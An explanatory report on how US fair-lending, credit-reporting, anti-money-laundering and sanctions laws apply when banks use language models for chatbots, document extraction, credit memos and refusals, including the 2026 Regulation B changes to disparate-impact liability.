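# Using language models in lending and customer checks: fair-lending, adverse-action and anti-money-laundering duties

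## Where language models are used in lending and customer checks, and which laws apply

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Banks and other lenders use LLMs at many stages of a loan, from a customer's first question to the last repayment, to answer questions, extract figures from documents, write summaries for the staff who make decisions, and sort through possible signs of money laundering. Some also use agents, which are systems built on an LLM that can take actions such as querying databases or sending messages. In the United States, a few federal laws on discrimination, credit reports, money laundering and sanctions govern this work. Congress passed the main ones between 1968 and 1977, before LLMs existed, and they apply whatever tools a lender uses.

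### One loan, from enquiry to open account

A woman who wants a mortgage from a bank where she has no account might start on its website, where a chatbot tells her about rates and what she will need to apply. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, listed chatbots among the uses of AI in finance, including some that can start the process of opening an account. Language models can also help the bank's staff at this stage. McKinsey's *Embracing generative AI in credit risk* describes tools that draft messages to clients, summarise meetings and suggest next steps.

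She then uploads payslips, bank statements and a tax return. A model can sort these, extract the figures, work out her income and point out a missing page. The Canadian bank TD already uses an agent to do this for real applications, its first AI agent according to *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026). According to Banking Exchange's *TD Launches Agentic AI to Improve Real Estate Secured Lending*, the agent also compares the figures with selected policy requirements, checks consents, searches for discrepancies and writes a summary memo for the underwriter, the employee who assesses the application. TD says this work took 15 hours on average before and now takes under three minutes.

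Because she is a new customer, the bank must also establish who she is and how much risk she poses. Banks call these checks know your customer (KYC). Staff or software examine her identity document and compare her name with government lists of people and firms the bank may not deal with (sanctions screening). GAO's table of uses includes spotting fake IDs, recognising different photos of the same person and screening clients against such lists, but most of the applications it describes ran on older kinds of machine learning. A language model is more likely to be used at the next step, after the screening software has raised an alert (a possible match or unusual transaction for review) and someone has to read the file and judge whether the person on the list is the mortgage applicant.

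The underwriter usually works from a credit memo, a few pages covering the applicant's income, debts and property and anything that looks doubtful. A language model can draft the memo and propose a risk rating, which lenders have traditionally produced with scorecards and other statistical models. The underwriter still makes the decision, but if they read only the memo, they rely entirely on what the model included.

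If the bank turns her down, it has taken what US law calls an adverse action, a term that also covers certain other unfavourable credit decisions. It must then send her an adverse-action notice that gives the principal reasons or tells her she may ask for them. A language model can write that notice even if no model was involved in the refusal. If the bank lends to her, its software continues to monitor her account for unusual transactions. A model can sort the resulting alerts, gather the history behind an alert, and draft a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report that a US financial firm files with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau.

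### How far lenders have got

Live use is easiest to document for paperwork and memos. Besides TD, ConnectOne Bank in New Jersey credits an agent from the software firm nCino with cutting the time spent on document tasks by 60% over three months (Lucy, 2026, *How ConnectOne Bank uses AI to save time on admin work*). BMO, another Canadian bank, says on its website that its tool Aura has moved from testing into selected commercial underwriting workflows, and that it expects to cut credit underwriting time by roughly half by fiscal 2028. The banks supplied all these numbers, which cover time but not how often the memos are wrong or which applicants the errors affect.

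TD's agent also covers only the stage before the credit decision at launch, according to PYMNTS's *Mortgage Underwriters Get an AI Agent Assist*, though TD plans agents for every stage through to funding. Customers Bank in Pennsylvania was still at the pilot stage in October 2026. Commercial loans there usually took 30 to 60 days to close, according to PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026), and the parent company says it is now scaling the process up.

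Industry-wide figures on AI in general are easier to find than figures on language models. The broadest recent set comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), whose respondents included 203 fintechs (technology-led finance firms) and 149 traditional institutions around the world.

| Use of AI, all kinds | Fully deployed | In pilot or development |
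|---|---|---|
| Process automation | 32% | 47% |
| Customer support | 27% | 46% |
| Fraud detection | 29% | 28% |
| Credit risk and underwriting | 26% | 28% |
| Money-laundering and KYC checks | 24% | 28% |
| Regulatory compliance | 14% | 27% |

Many of the firms in the credit row may be using statistical models that don't process language. In the same survey, 71% of firms reported adopting generative AI (AI that creates text, images or other content, a category that includes language models) and 52% reported adopting agents, but only 23% had taken agents beyond the pilot stage. The list of 28 uses has no separate entry for wording refusals, screening names or drafting SARs, so there is little evidence of how many firms use language models for those steps.

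Surveys that cover only generative AI differ on how far US banks have adopted it. In EMARKETER's *Nearly half of US banks have rolled out genAI in 2025*, which draws on data from the consultancy EY-Parthenon, 47% of US banking decision-makers reported a full rollout, up from 10% in 2023. In March 2026 the American Bankers Association, the industry's main trade body, found that generative AI was still at an early stage and tightly controlled. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA survey* (2026), its members preferred to use it for tasks such as policy analysis, compliance testing and document review rather than for dealing with customers or making autonomous decisions. The two surveys probably count different things. GAO found a regional institution piloting a chatbot that answers employees' questions about internal policies, and a bank that completed such a project could accurately report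 a rollout even though borrowers would see no change.

Smaller banks are at an earlier stage of adopting AI. In the *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026), run by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), about 53% of respondents were piloting AI or using it in a limited way. In Wolf & Company's *Survey Results*, also on community banks, 40% had defined pilots, 25% had moved a trial into production, and 30% had only ad hoc tools or features built into a vendor's product.

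On credit, McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business* reports that most institutions are testing uses and that most banks have only recently begun to deploy agents. Celent, a research firm, found two-thirds of the US retail lenders it surveyed "in production or development", which combines lenders already using the technology with those still building it. A seller of lending software hosts the study. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes the most extensive use of the three, with banks letting AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. It is unclear whether the scoring comes from language models. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 research papers from 2020 to 2025 on that idea, but a published method is not evidence that a lender uses it.

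ProSight Financial Association's *AI in Risk Management* reports that 54% of respondents to its 2026 survey of bank chief risk officers had AI of some kind in production. Monitoring for financial crime and generating reports were among the most successful uses.

### The US laws

A lender's supervisor depends mostly on its charter. According to GAO, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervises the other insured state-chartered banks. The National Credit Union Administration supervises federal credit unions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces the federal consumer financial laws, and it alone examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets for compliance with them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)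 covers many nonbank lenders.

Congress passed **the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)** in 1974 and widened it in 1976. It forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants in any aspect of a credit transaction on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, or the good-faith use of rights under consumer credit law. It covers loans to businesses as well as consumers, and it applies to anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions, whether or not they are a bank. The CFPB writes Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, including those on adverse-action notices. The CFPB, the bank regulators and the FTC enforce the act, each for the lenders under its jurisdiction. The Justice Department and applicants can also sue.

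**The Fair Housing Act** of 1968 covers loans to buy, build, repair or improve a home, and loans secured by one. It applies to lenders, firms that buy such loans, brokers and appraisers. Its protected characteristics overlap with ECOA's, but it adds disability and familial status (chiefly, having children under 18) and leaves out age and marital status. The Department of Housing and Urban Development investigates complaints, the Justice Department litigates, and people who suffer discrimination can sue on their own.

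**The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)** of 1970 governs consumer reports, which contain information about a person and come from a consumer reporting agency such as a credit bureau. It binds the agencies, the firms that supply them with data and the firms that use their reports. A lender needs a permitted purpose to obtain a report. If it refuses someone even partly because of the report, it must tell them so, name the agency, and explain their right to get a free copy and dispute errors. The CFPB, the FTC, the bank regulators and the states share enforcement, and consumers can sue over many violations.

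**The Bank Secrecy Act**, also from 1970, is the main US law against money laundering. It covers banks, credit unions, securities brokers, money transmitters, casinos, non-bank mortgage lenders and some other businesses. Many other non-bank lenders fall outside it. Banks must run an anti-money-laundering programme, identify their customers, keep records and file SARs. FinCEN administers the act but leaves most bank examinations to the banks' usual supervisors. The Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases.

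**The sanctions rules** apply most widely, binding every US person and company. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers them, mostly under a 1977 statute on economic emergencies. Banks run screening software because OFAC can impose a civil penalty for a forbidden transaction even on a firm that did not know whom it was dealing with, though no general rule requires the software. The Justice Department prosecutes wilful violations.

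The mortgage applicant brings all five into play in a single afternoon.

### Two kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating an applicant worse because of a prohibited basis, openly or through a stand-in for it. A loan officer who asks a Black applicant for a larger deposit than a white applicant with an equivalent file has done this, even without ill will. Writing the same preference into a prompt, for example by telling a model to rate applications with certain surnames more cautiously, would also be disparate treatment.

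Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without a business need that justifies it. For example, a lender might refuse every mortgage below $100,000. If Black families in its area are more likely to buy cheaper homes, the policy excludes them disproportionately, and the lender would have to show a real business reason, such as small loans costing more to service than they earn. Whether a lender can be liable for disparate impact depends on the statute and, under ECOA, on a 2026 change to Regulation B.

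### What sets a language model apart from a scorecard

Lenders worked out how to comply with these laws largely by using credit scorecards, which are simple. A scorecard might award up to 60 points for payment history, 50 for low debt relative to income and 40 for time in the current job, with a pass mark of 110. An applicant who gets 55, 20 and 30 has a total of 105, so the lender refuses her. She fell short of the maximum by 5, 30 and 10 points, so debt is the leading reason for the refusal. Anyone with the table can check this, and the same inputs always give the same score.

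Very little of this carries over to a language model that rates applicants. One reason is that the model takes in free text, which Golec and AlabdulJalil present as its main attraction because much information relevant to credit never reaches a spreadsheet. But a letter explaining a missed payment may also mention things the scorecard has no column for, such as a divorce, a church or maternity leave. Even the letter's writing style can act as a proxy, a piece of information that stands in for a prohibited basis.

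The model also doesn't work from a fixed list of factors. A lender can instruct it to consider only income and debts, but it still receives the rest of the letter, and the lender can't tell from the rating alone whether that text affected the result. Other machine-learning models fall somewhere in between, because the lender knows which inputs they had, even though their workings may be hard to follow.

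Language models' answers also vary, because the models commonly pick each word partly at random. The same file can be rated medium risk on one run and high risk on the next, and a small change of wording in the prompt or the application can have the same effect. This complicates the oldest test for disparate treatment, which compares two similar applicants from different groups. One such comparison proves little if the model sometimes gives different answers for the same applicant.

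A language model asked why it rated a file as high risk will produce a fluent paragraph, generated in the same way as any other text. Nothing guarantees its faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason matches what actually drove the output. Golec and AlabdulJalil class such written justifications as one mechanism of explainability, alongside prompts that have the model write out intermediate steps. A lender that has to give true reasons for a refusal should be slower to accept these justifications as explanations. GAO notes that poor explainability can hinder independent review and make compliance harder. This problem is easy to miss with a language model because it always produces an explanation when asked.

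Finally, the lender often does not control the model. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of firms used internal workflows built on outside foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI supply. When a supplier updates its model, ratings can shift even though the lender has changed nothing. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that small banks are the most affected and that their executives want regulatory standards to account for the added risk. GAO found that, as of February 2025, the federal regulator of credit unions had no authority to examine technology suppliers.

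How much of this matters depends on what the model does. If it only copies figures from payslips and a scorecard rates the applicant, the rating factors stay fixed and the main risk is that the model misreads a number.

### No exemption for models

None of the five laws exempts decisions that a model made or helped to make. GAO found in 2025 that US regulators have mostly overseen AI through existing laws, guidance and examinations. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, observes that recent federal guidance stopped short of AI rules but argues that examiners already have usable tools. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that scrutiny was increasing, with the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators questioning banks about advanced models, including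 whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems.

In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 38% of regulators said the regulated firm should be primarily accountable for mistakes, compared with 18% of firms and 16% of AI vendors. Firms and vendors more often preferred to decide case by case. US lending law leaves lenders less room to do so. A contract with a vendor can settle who pays for an error, but the lender still owes the applicant notice and fair treatment.

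## Deciding which duties a particular use triggers

Before building anything, a lender can work out most of its duties to an applicant by asking five questions in order: whether the use involves credit, whether there is an application yet, which kind of evaluation system the model belongs to, whether the model uses a consumer report, and how much of the decision the model makes. The legal tests are in Regulation B, the CFPB's official commentary on it, and the FCRA. Their drafters had loan officers and scorecards in mind, so some answers for language models are inferences.

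### Is it credit?

ECOA applies only to credit. The CFPB's Regulation B defines credit as the right to defer payment of a debt, or to buy property or services and pay later. Under the CFPB's commentary on the definitions (*Comment for 1002.2*), this applies regardless of the number of instalments or whether there is a finance charge, so letting a customer pay for a sofa in three interest-free instalments counts as credit.

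Opening a savings account does not trigger ECOA, because the customer isn't deferring a debt. A model that checks a new depositor's identity comes under the Bank Secrecy Act and the sanctions rules, and the FCRA may also apply if the bank turns the person away because of a consumer report. If the bank uses the same model on a mortgage applicant, ECOA applies too, because Regulation B's definition of a credit transaction covers every aspect of an applicant's dealings with a creditor, including investigation procedures and collection.

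Some outside firms have duties of their own. Under the commentary, even a prospective buyer of the loan is a creditor if its willingness to buy influences the lending decision. Firms that only refer applicants to lenders, or choose lenders for them, must still obey the rules against discrimination and discouragement. Those rules probably cover a comparison website whose chatbot picks lenders. A company that supplies a general-purpose model and has no influence over lending decisions probably isn't a creditor, but one that also sets the lender's cut-off score might be.

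### Is there an application yet?

An application is an oral or written request for credit that follows the lender's procedures, which include its actual practice as well as its written policy. If a bank requires a form but its staff also make decisions on oral requests, an oral request is an application. By the same logic, if a bank's chatbot gives people credit decisions, a request for credit made in the chat is an application too.

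Suppose a visitor tells a bank's chatbot that she earns $58,000, has $15,000 saved and went bankrupt four years ago, and then asks whether she can get a mortgage. The chatbot could explain the bank's limits on debt and loan size, add that the bank would need to see her full circumstances, and offer a form. The commentary gives almost the same exchange, but with a human employee, as an example of a mere enquiry.

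The chatbot could go further and use her figures to estimate the loan amount and rate she might qualify for, while explaining how to apply and what the bank will examine. This is a prequalification. The bank may still treat it as an enquiry under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, which covers notices.

If the chatbot instead tells her that the bank would not approve a mortgage because of the bankruptcy, the bank has denied an application and owes her an adverse-action notice, even though she never filled in a form. Whether an inquiry becomes an application depends on how the creditor responds, not on what the consumer asked for. The commentary uses a bankruptcy as its own example. The ABA Banking Journal (2023) gave the same reading in answer to a banker's question, saying that a bank can approve a prequalification orally but a refusal needs a written notice.

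The commentary does not mention chatbots, so treating a chatbot's reply as the bank's is an inference, though a bank would struggle to disown a reply from its own website. A softer answer, such as "approval is unlikely with a recent bankruptcy", is harder to classify. The test is whether the creditor has evaluated the person's information, decided to decline and communicated that decision, and a warning about poor odds might or might not meet it. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, a few test conversations won't show whether its replies will count as refusals. The bank can bar the model from assessing individuals and monitor its replies, or it can accept that some chats will end in refusals and set up a way to send the adverse-action notice. For telephone applications, the lender must ask for a name and address before it can consider its duty met,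 and a chatbot dealing with an anonymous visitor should probably do the same.

A preapproval request is an application from the start if the bank's programme involves comprehensively analysing creditworthiness and then committing in writing to lend up to a stated amount. If the programme doesn't include written commitments, the prequalification rules apply. The ban on discouraging applicants applies even to pure enquiries, although the CFPB narrowed it in 2026 to focus on statements of intent to discriminate, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

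### Is the system "empirically derived" or "judgmental"?

Under Regulation B, a system for evaluating applicants is either an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound, credit scoring system" or a judgmental system, which means any other system. To qualify as the first kind, a system must evaluate applicants "mechanically, based on key attributes" and meet all four criteria in section 1002.2(p)(1). A model that reads free text and may rate the same file differently on two runs fits the first of these requirements poorly.

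| Criterion | A general-purpose model with a prompt |
|---|---|
| Its data come from an empirical comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period | Fails: the developer trained it on general text, not on a sample of borrowers and their repayment records |
| Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness for the legitimate business interests of the creditor using it | Doubtful: the prompt has this purpose, but the model underneath doesn't |
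| Its developers built and validated it with accepted statistical methods | Probably fails: a lender can validate the ratings against later defaults, but writing a prompt is not a statistical method of development |
| The creditor revalidates it periodically and adjusts it to keep it predictive | Possible, though a supplier's update can change the model between tests |

These conclusions are inferences, and the first is the most certain. A lender that trained a model on its own past applications and their outcomes would have a better case for meeting the definition. A lender could also buy such a system, but would have to validate it on its own borrowers once it had enough of them. If the system failed, it would lose its status for that lender. The 2026 amendments to Regulation B took effect on July 21, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), and a September copy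 of the regulation on Lexaris still has this definition.

A prompted model is therefore legally a judgmental system, even if no human exercises any judgment. A lender may still automate decisions with a system that fails the test, according to BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, because the definition exists only to determine how the system may use age. The commentary on reasons for refusals also distinguishes scored from judgmental decisions, but the label changes what a lender may do only in the use of age.

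A qualifying scorecard can award points for age directly if applicants aged 62 or over get at least as many as the most favoured younger group. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, a lender using a judgmental system can't base a decision or the loan's terms on age, and may consider it only to assess some other "pertinent element of creditworthiness", case by case. For example, an underwriter may ask whether a 63-year-old's income will last until the loan matures, or give less weight to a short work history because the applicant is 22. If a lender combines a qualifying scorecard with a language model, only the scorecard can use age directly.

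The model's input often reveals an applicant's age, even when no one intends it to, through a passport, a graduation year or a mention of grandchildren. The lender would be wise to remove dates of birth unless it can name the element of creditworthiness they help to assess. Lenders must also judge the reliability of alimony, part-time wages, retirement benefits and public assistance from the applicant's own circumstances, not from statistics about a group. A general-purpose model may well have learned generalisations about such income from its training text, and a lender would struggle to show that they did not affect a rating.

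### Does a consumer report go into the model?

Which duties apply depends on where a record came from as much as on its contents. If an applicant downloads six months of bank statements and uploads them for the lender, they are not a consumer report, because she is not a consumer reporting agency. If the lender buys the same transactions from a company that gathers account data for a fee and sells it for use in credit decisions, they probably are a consumer report. A refusal based on the purchased data would then trigger the FCRA's notice and dispute rights, even if the figures and the prompt were identical.

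A letter from an applicant's old landlord about her rent is not a consumer report, because the U.S. Code's *Definitions; rules of construction* excludes information solely about the reporting firm's own transactions or experiences with the person. But the CFPB's commentary notes that the FCRA also requires a disclosure when a creditor relies on information from a source other than the applicant or the creditor's own files. Once a prompt has merged a dozen documents, nobody can tell from the model's output where each one came from, so the lender needs to label each document's source before the model reads it.

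Whether the vendor is itself a consumer reporting agency is less certain. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for fees or on a cooperative nonprofit basis, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties". In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), a couple sued Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. Lenders had run the couple's details through Fannie Mae's underwriting software, and three of the eight resulting reports wrongly showed a recent foreclosure. The couple had actually had a short sale, which ruled out a loan for two years, while a foreclosure ruled one out for seven. A jury awarded them $30,000, but the Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. It held that Fannie Mae's purpose was to tell lenders which loans it would buy, not to furnish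 reports on people, and it left open whether the software assembled or evaluated information. The dissenting judge thought that Fannie Mae took on an agency's responsibilities when it reported the foreclosure.

The Fannie Mae ruling gives a vendor of language models only limited help. The vendor can point out, as the court did about Fannie Mae, that its software uses only information that lenders and credit bureaus supply. But unlike Fannie Mae, it doesn't buy mortgages, and if it sells ratings of applicants, it will have trouble showing that it produces them for any purpose other than selling them.

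A hiring lawsuit raises the question of whether a company that scores people with a language model is a reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). Two job applicants sued Eightfold AI in January 2026, alleging that it scores candidates with its own large language model and is an unregistered reporting agency, according to Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges the company compiles data scraped from social media and other online sources. Eightfold argues that the FCRA does not cover software that analyses information consumers provide for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The FCRA has one definition of a reporting agency for both employment and credit, so a ruling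 would matter to lenders too.

Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users* (2024) describes a broad 2024 CFPB circular under which a firm that collects consumer data to train a scoring algorithm for employers could be a consumer reporting agency. The CFPB has since withdrawn much of its older guidance, so it is safer to plan around the statute. Under the statute's wording, a vendor that processes only the lender's files can fairly argue that it is not an agency. That argument is much weaker if the vendor adds facts from the web or from other clients. A lender that runs its own AI agent to search the web is not furnishing a report to anyone else, but it is still using outside information.

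### Does the model decide, recommend or only summarise?

A lender that uses a language model only to summarise information for a credit evaluation is still subject to ECOA and Regulation B. These apply to every method of credit evaluation, whether judgmental or scored, according to the Federal Reserve's copy of the commentary.

A summary can also determine the outcome. For example, an applicant might have missed two car payments while in hospital and caught up within a month. His file contains the hospital's letter and the later payments, but the model's memo includes only the missed ones. The underwriter reads the memo and refuses the loan. She made the decision and her reason is sincere, but she might have approved the loan if the memo had included the letter and the later payments.

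Under the commentary, reasons for a refusal must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In a judgmental system, they must come from the factors in the applicant's record that the person deciding actually reviewed. If the underwriter read only the memo, the sensible inference is that she reviewed only the factors in it and can't cite anything else in the file. If a model recommends refusal because of unstable income, and the underwriter agrees with a click but then picks "excessive debt" from a menu, the notice is false even though a human signed it.

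### Three uses worked through

**Document extraction.** When a model copies income from payslips into a qualifying scorecard that makes the decision, the scorecard probably keeps its status. The reasons for a refusal come from the factors it scored. The risk comes from extraction errors. The lender has 30 days to notify the applicant once it has everything it normally considers, and it isn't clear that this period pauses if the model overlooks an uploaded page. The lender also can't give "incomplete application" as its reason if it had enough information to decide. Regulation B excuses some inadvertent errors, including electronic ones, but only if the lender can show that it maintained procedures reasonably adapted to avoid them. A lender that never compared the model's figures with the payslips would have little evidence of such procedures.

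A model may draft a **credit memo** for an underwriter, who reads it before deciding on an applicant whom the scorecard has passed or placed in a grey band. If she passed the scorecard but failed the underwriter's review, the reasons given for the refusal must come from the review, even where the scorecard considered the same factors. If she was in the grey band, they must come from both. The limits on considering age apply to the review and, by inference, to the memo that feeds it. If the memo draws on a credit report and the underwriter refuses partly because of that report, the lender must also give the FCRA notice.

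If a prompted language model rates the file and software automatically sends the refusal, all the notice duties apply. The commentary on judgmental systems refers to factors reviewed by "the person making the decision". No person makes the decision here, so the lender must rely on the general rule that reasons describe the factors actually considered, which are hard to establish for a language model. A fixed rule outside the model is much easier to explain. If the software refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the lender must disclose that specific factor. A lender that offers a smaller loan must still send the notice unless the applicant accepts the offer.

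In the table below, "text" means the answer follows from the words of a law, regulation or official commentary, and "inference" means it extends those words to a case they don't mention. For home loans, the Fair Housing Act applies alongside ECOA.

| Use | Duties triggered | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot explains general loan terms | ECOA's discouragement rule; no adverse-action notice | Text |
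| Chatbot tells someone they would not qualify | ECOA notice; FCRA notice if it relied on a consumer report | Text on the refusal; inference that the chatbot's reply is the lender's |
| Extraction of figures for a scorecard | ECOA's discrimination rules; 30-day deadline; reasons from the scored factors | Text, except that the scorecard's unchanged status is an inference |
| Credit memo for an underwriter | ECOA's discrimination rules and limits on age; reasons from what the underwriter reviewed; FCRA notice if a consumer report contributed to a refusal | Text on the underwriter; inference on the memo |
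| Automatic refusal by a prompted model | The same, with reasons from what the model actually considered | Text on the notice; inference that the system is judgmental |
| Vendor's model adds facts it gathered about applicants | FCRA notice and dispute rights; agency duties for the vendor | Inference |
| Identity check or name screening for a savings account | Bank Secrecy Act and sanctions rules; FCRA if the bank uses a consumer report; not ECOA | Text |
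| The same check on a loan applicant | All of these, plus ECOA | Text |
| Drafting a suspicious activity report | Bank Secrecy Act, including confidentiality | Text |

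## Choosing the discrimination standard to test against in the United States

Almost every use of a language model on a loan application is subject to ECOA's ban on discrimination, but regulators, states and advocacy groups now disagree about what the ban covers. Suppose a lender uses a model to rate applications for personal loans, partly from a short letter explaining why the applicant needs the money. The model gives lower ratings to people who write as if they learned English late in life. Nobody at the lender intended this, and the writing style doesn't help predict who will repay. Until July 2026, Regulation B treated such a result as possible discrimination by national origin. It now permits the ratings unless somebody intended the result. The lender could still be liable if the loan were a mortgage or if the applicants lived in New Jersey.

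### How the effects test came and went

Disparate impact began in employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a power company's job criteria that disproportionately eliminated Black applicants and had no significant relation to job performance (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Court held that the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act prohibited such criteria regardless of the company's intent. When Congress added race, religion, national origin and age to ECOA in 1976, a Senate committee report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices, with *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve, which wrote Regulation B at the time, added this "effects test" to it in 1977.

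Under the old commentary, a creditor could defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it met a legitimate business need that less disparate means couldn't reasonably meet as well. The lender in the example would have had no defence, because writing style didn't help it predict repayment. The Justice Department and the main lending regulators jointly endorsed this reading of ECOA in 1994, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), an analysis by the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center.

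The reversal started with Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". A president can't amend a statute by order but can direct how agencies enforce it. The OCC removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), and the FDIC made a similar change to its examination manual. In spring 2026 the CFPB told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Federal examiners had therefore largely stopped looking for disparate impact before the regulation changed.

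### What the 2026 rule says

The CFPB published its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in the Federal Register on 22 April as document 2026-07804, and it took effect on 21 July. The agency received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them hostile, and adopted it unchanged. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the CFPB had not denied disparate-impact liability under ECOA in nearly 50 years.

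Section 1002.6(a) now states that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The new commentary adds that the act doesn't prohibit facially neutral practices, meaning those that don't refer to a prohibited basis. The one exception is for neutral criteria that function as proxies for a protected characteristic and that a creditor has "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that ground.

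In the example, writing style functions as a proxy for national origin, but the lender didn't intend it to. Intent is harder to judge if the lender's analysts find the pattern in March and the lender is still running the same model in December. Knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it, and the rule doesn't specify whether a lender that knowingly keeps a proxy has "applied" it with intention. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to declare that statistical imbalances alone can't establish disparate treatment. The CFPB declined and left the question to the courts, so a plaintiff could still offer the ignored finding as evidence of intent.

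The word "advantaging" also creates a risk for a lender that swaps one neutral input for another to approve more Black applicants, because the exception might cover that too. The wording is probably deliberate, since Attorney General Pam Bondi used almost the same phrase in July 2025 when she warned universities and other recipients of federal funds against using proxies for race.

There is also no agreed way to tell when an input has become a proxy. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law-journal article, finds no clear legal test and proposes one that would favour the decision tool with the weakest total proxy power. The proposed test is not law, and it would be awkward to apply to a language model because there is no fixed list of variables whose proxy power a lender could add up.

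The rule also narrows the ban on **discouragement**. The ban used to cover statements that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis, from applying, and the commentary extended it to "acts or practices". It now covers only words and images directed at applicants or prospective applicants, and only if the creditor knows or has reason to know that they would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms on a prohibited basis. Decisions about where to open branches or place advertisements no longer count as discouragement, and encouraging one group can't count as discouraging another.

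A chatbot's replies are written words, so they remain within the ban. The commentary's examples still include telling a retired person not to bother applying and using interview scripts that discourage people on a prohibited basis. A chatbot's standing instructions look much like an interview script. A model that only decides who sees an advertisement now falls outside this part of Regulation B. NCLC expects this to increase digital redlining, with lenders showing their best products to selected audiences and steering other groups towards worse ones.

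Finally, the rule restricts **special purpose credit programmes**, which ECOA allows lenders to set up for people who would otherwise go without credit. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. If they use another prohibited basis, such as age or religion, they need evidence that each borrower would otherwise have gone without the credit because of that characteristic. The CFPB then withdrew its 2020 guidance on such programmes as outdated, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. The programmes accounted for only about 0.8% of the mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac acquired in 2023. But a for-profit lender that finds a racial gap in its model's approvals can no longer offset it with a programme open only to the group approved less often.

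### Does ECOA itself cover effects?

A regulation can't remove liability that the statute creates, so ECOA's wording matters. The act prohibits discrimination against an applicant "on the basis of" race and the other listed characteristics. The CFPB compares this with two statutes in which the Supreme Court found disparate-impact liability. The age-discrimination law for employers covers acts that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. These phrases describe results, and ECOA contains nothing similar, so the agency concludes that the act covers only intentional discrimination.

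This argument fits badly with a 2015 Supreme Court holding that section 805, the Fair Housing Act's lending provision, covers disparate impact, even though that section has no phrase about results either. The CFPB answers that section 805 also contains an exemption for appraisers who consider factors other than race and the other protected characteristics. An appraiser who values a house partly by the local schools hasn't acted because of race, so the exemption would be pointless if the law covered only intent. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, let creditors ask about or use a prohibited basis itself, such as age in a qualifying scorecard, and so excuse conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment.

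Opponents of the rule argue that ECOA's text covers unintentional discrimination. ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, a phrase *Griggs* had used three years before Congress passed the law. ECOA also requires courts setting punitive damages to consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that violations can be unintentional. The CFPB replies that *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, and that the damages provision may only distinguish degrees of intent, such as purpose and recklessness.

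Besides the Senate report, they also point out that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. Commenters who supported the rule objected that the Senate report came two years after the 1974 wording and that committee reports are not law. The CFPB answers that legislative history can't make up for the absence of any words in the act about results, and that Congress's later failure to change ECOA is little evidence that it approved of the effects test.

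Regulators have consistently supported the effects test for 50 years. NCLC says the courts have too, but the appeals courts have said less about it. The Ninth Circuit accepted the test in 1982, in a case about American Express cancelling a woman's card after her husband died. The Fifth Circuit agreed in 1987, but the Supreme Court later vacated that decision on other grounds. Two other circuits assumed the point without deciding it. By contrast, when the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, it could cite nine appeals courts.

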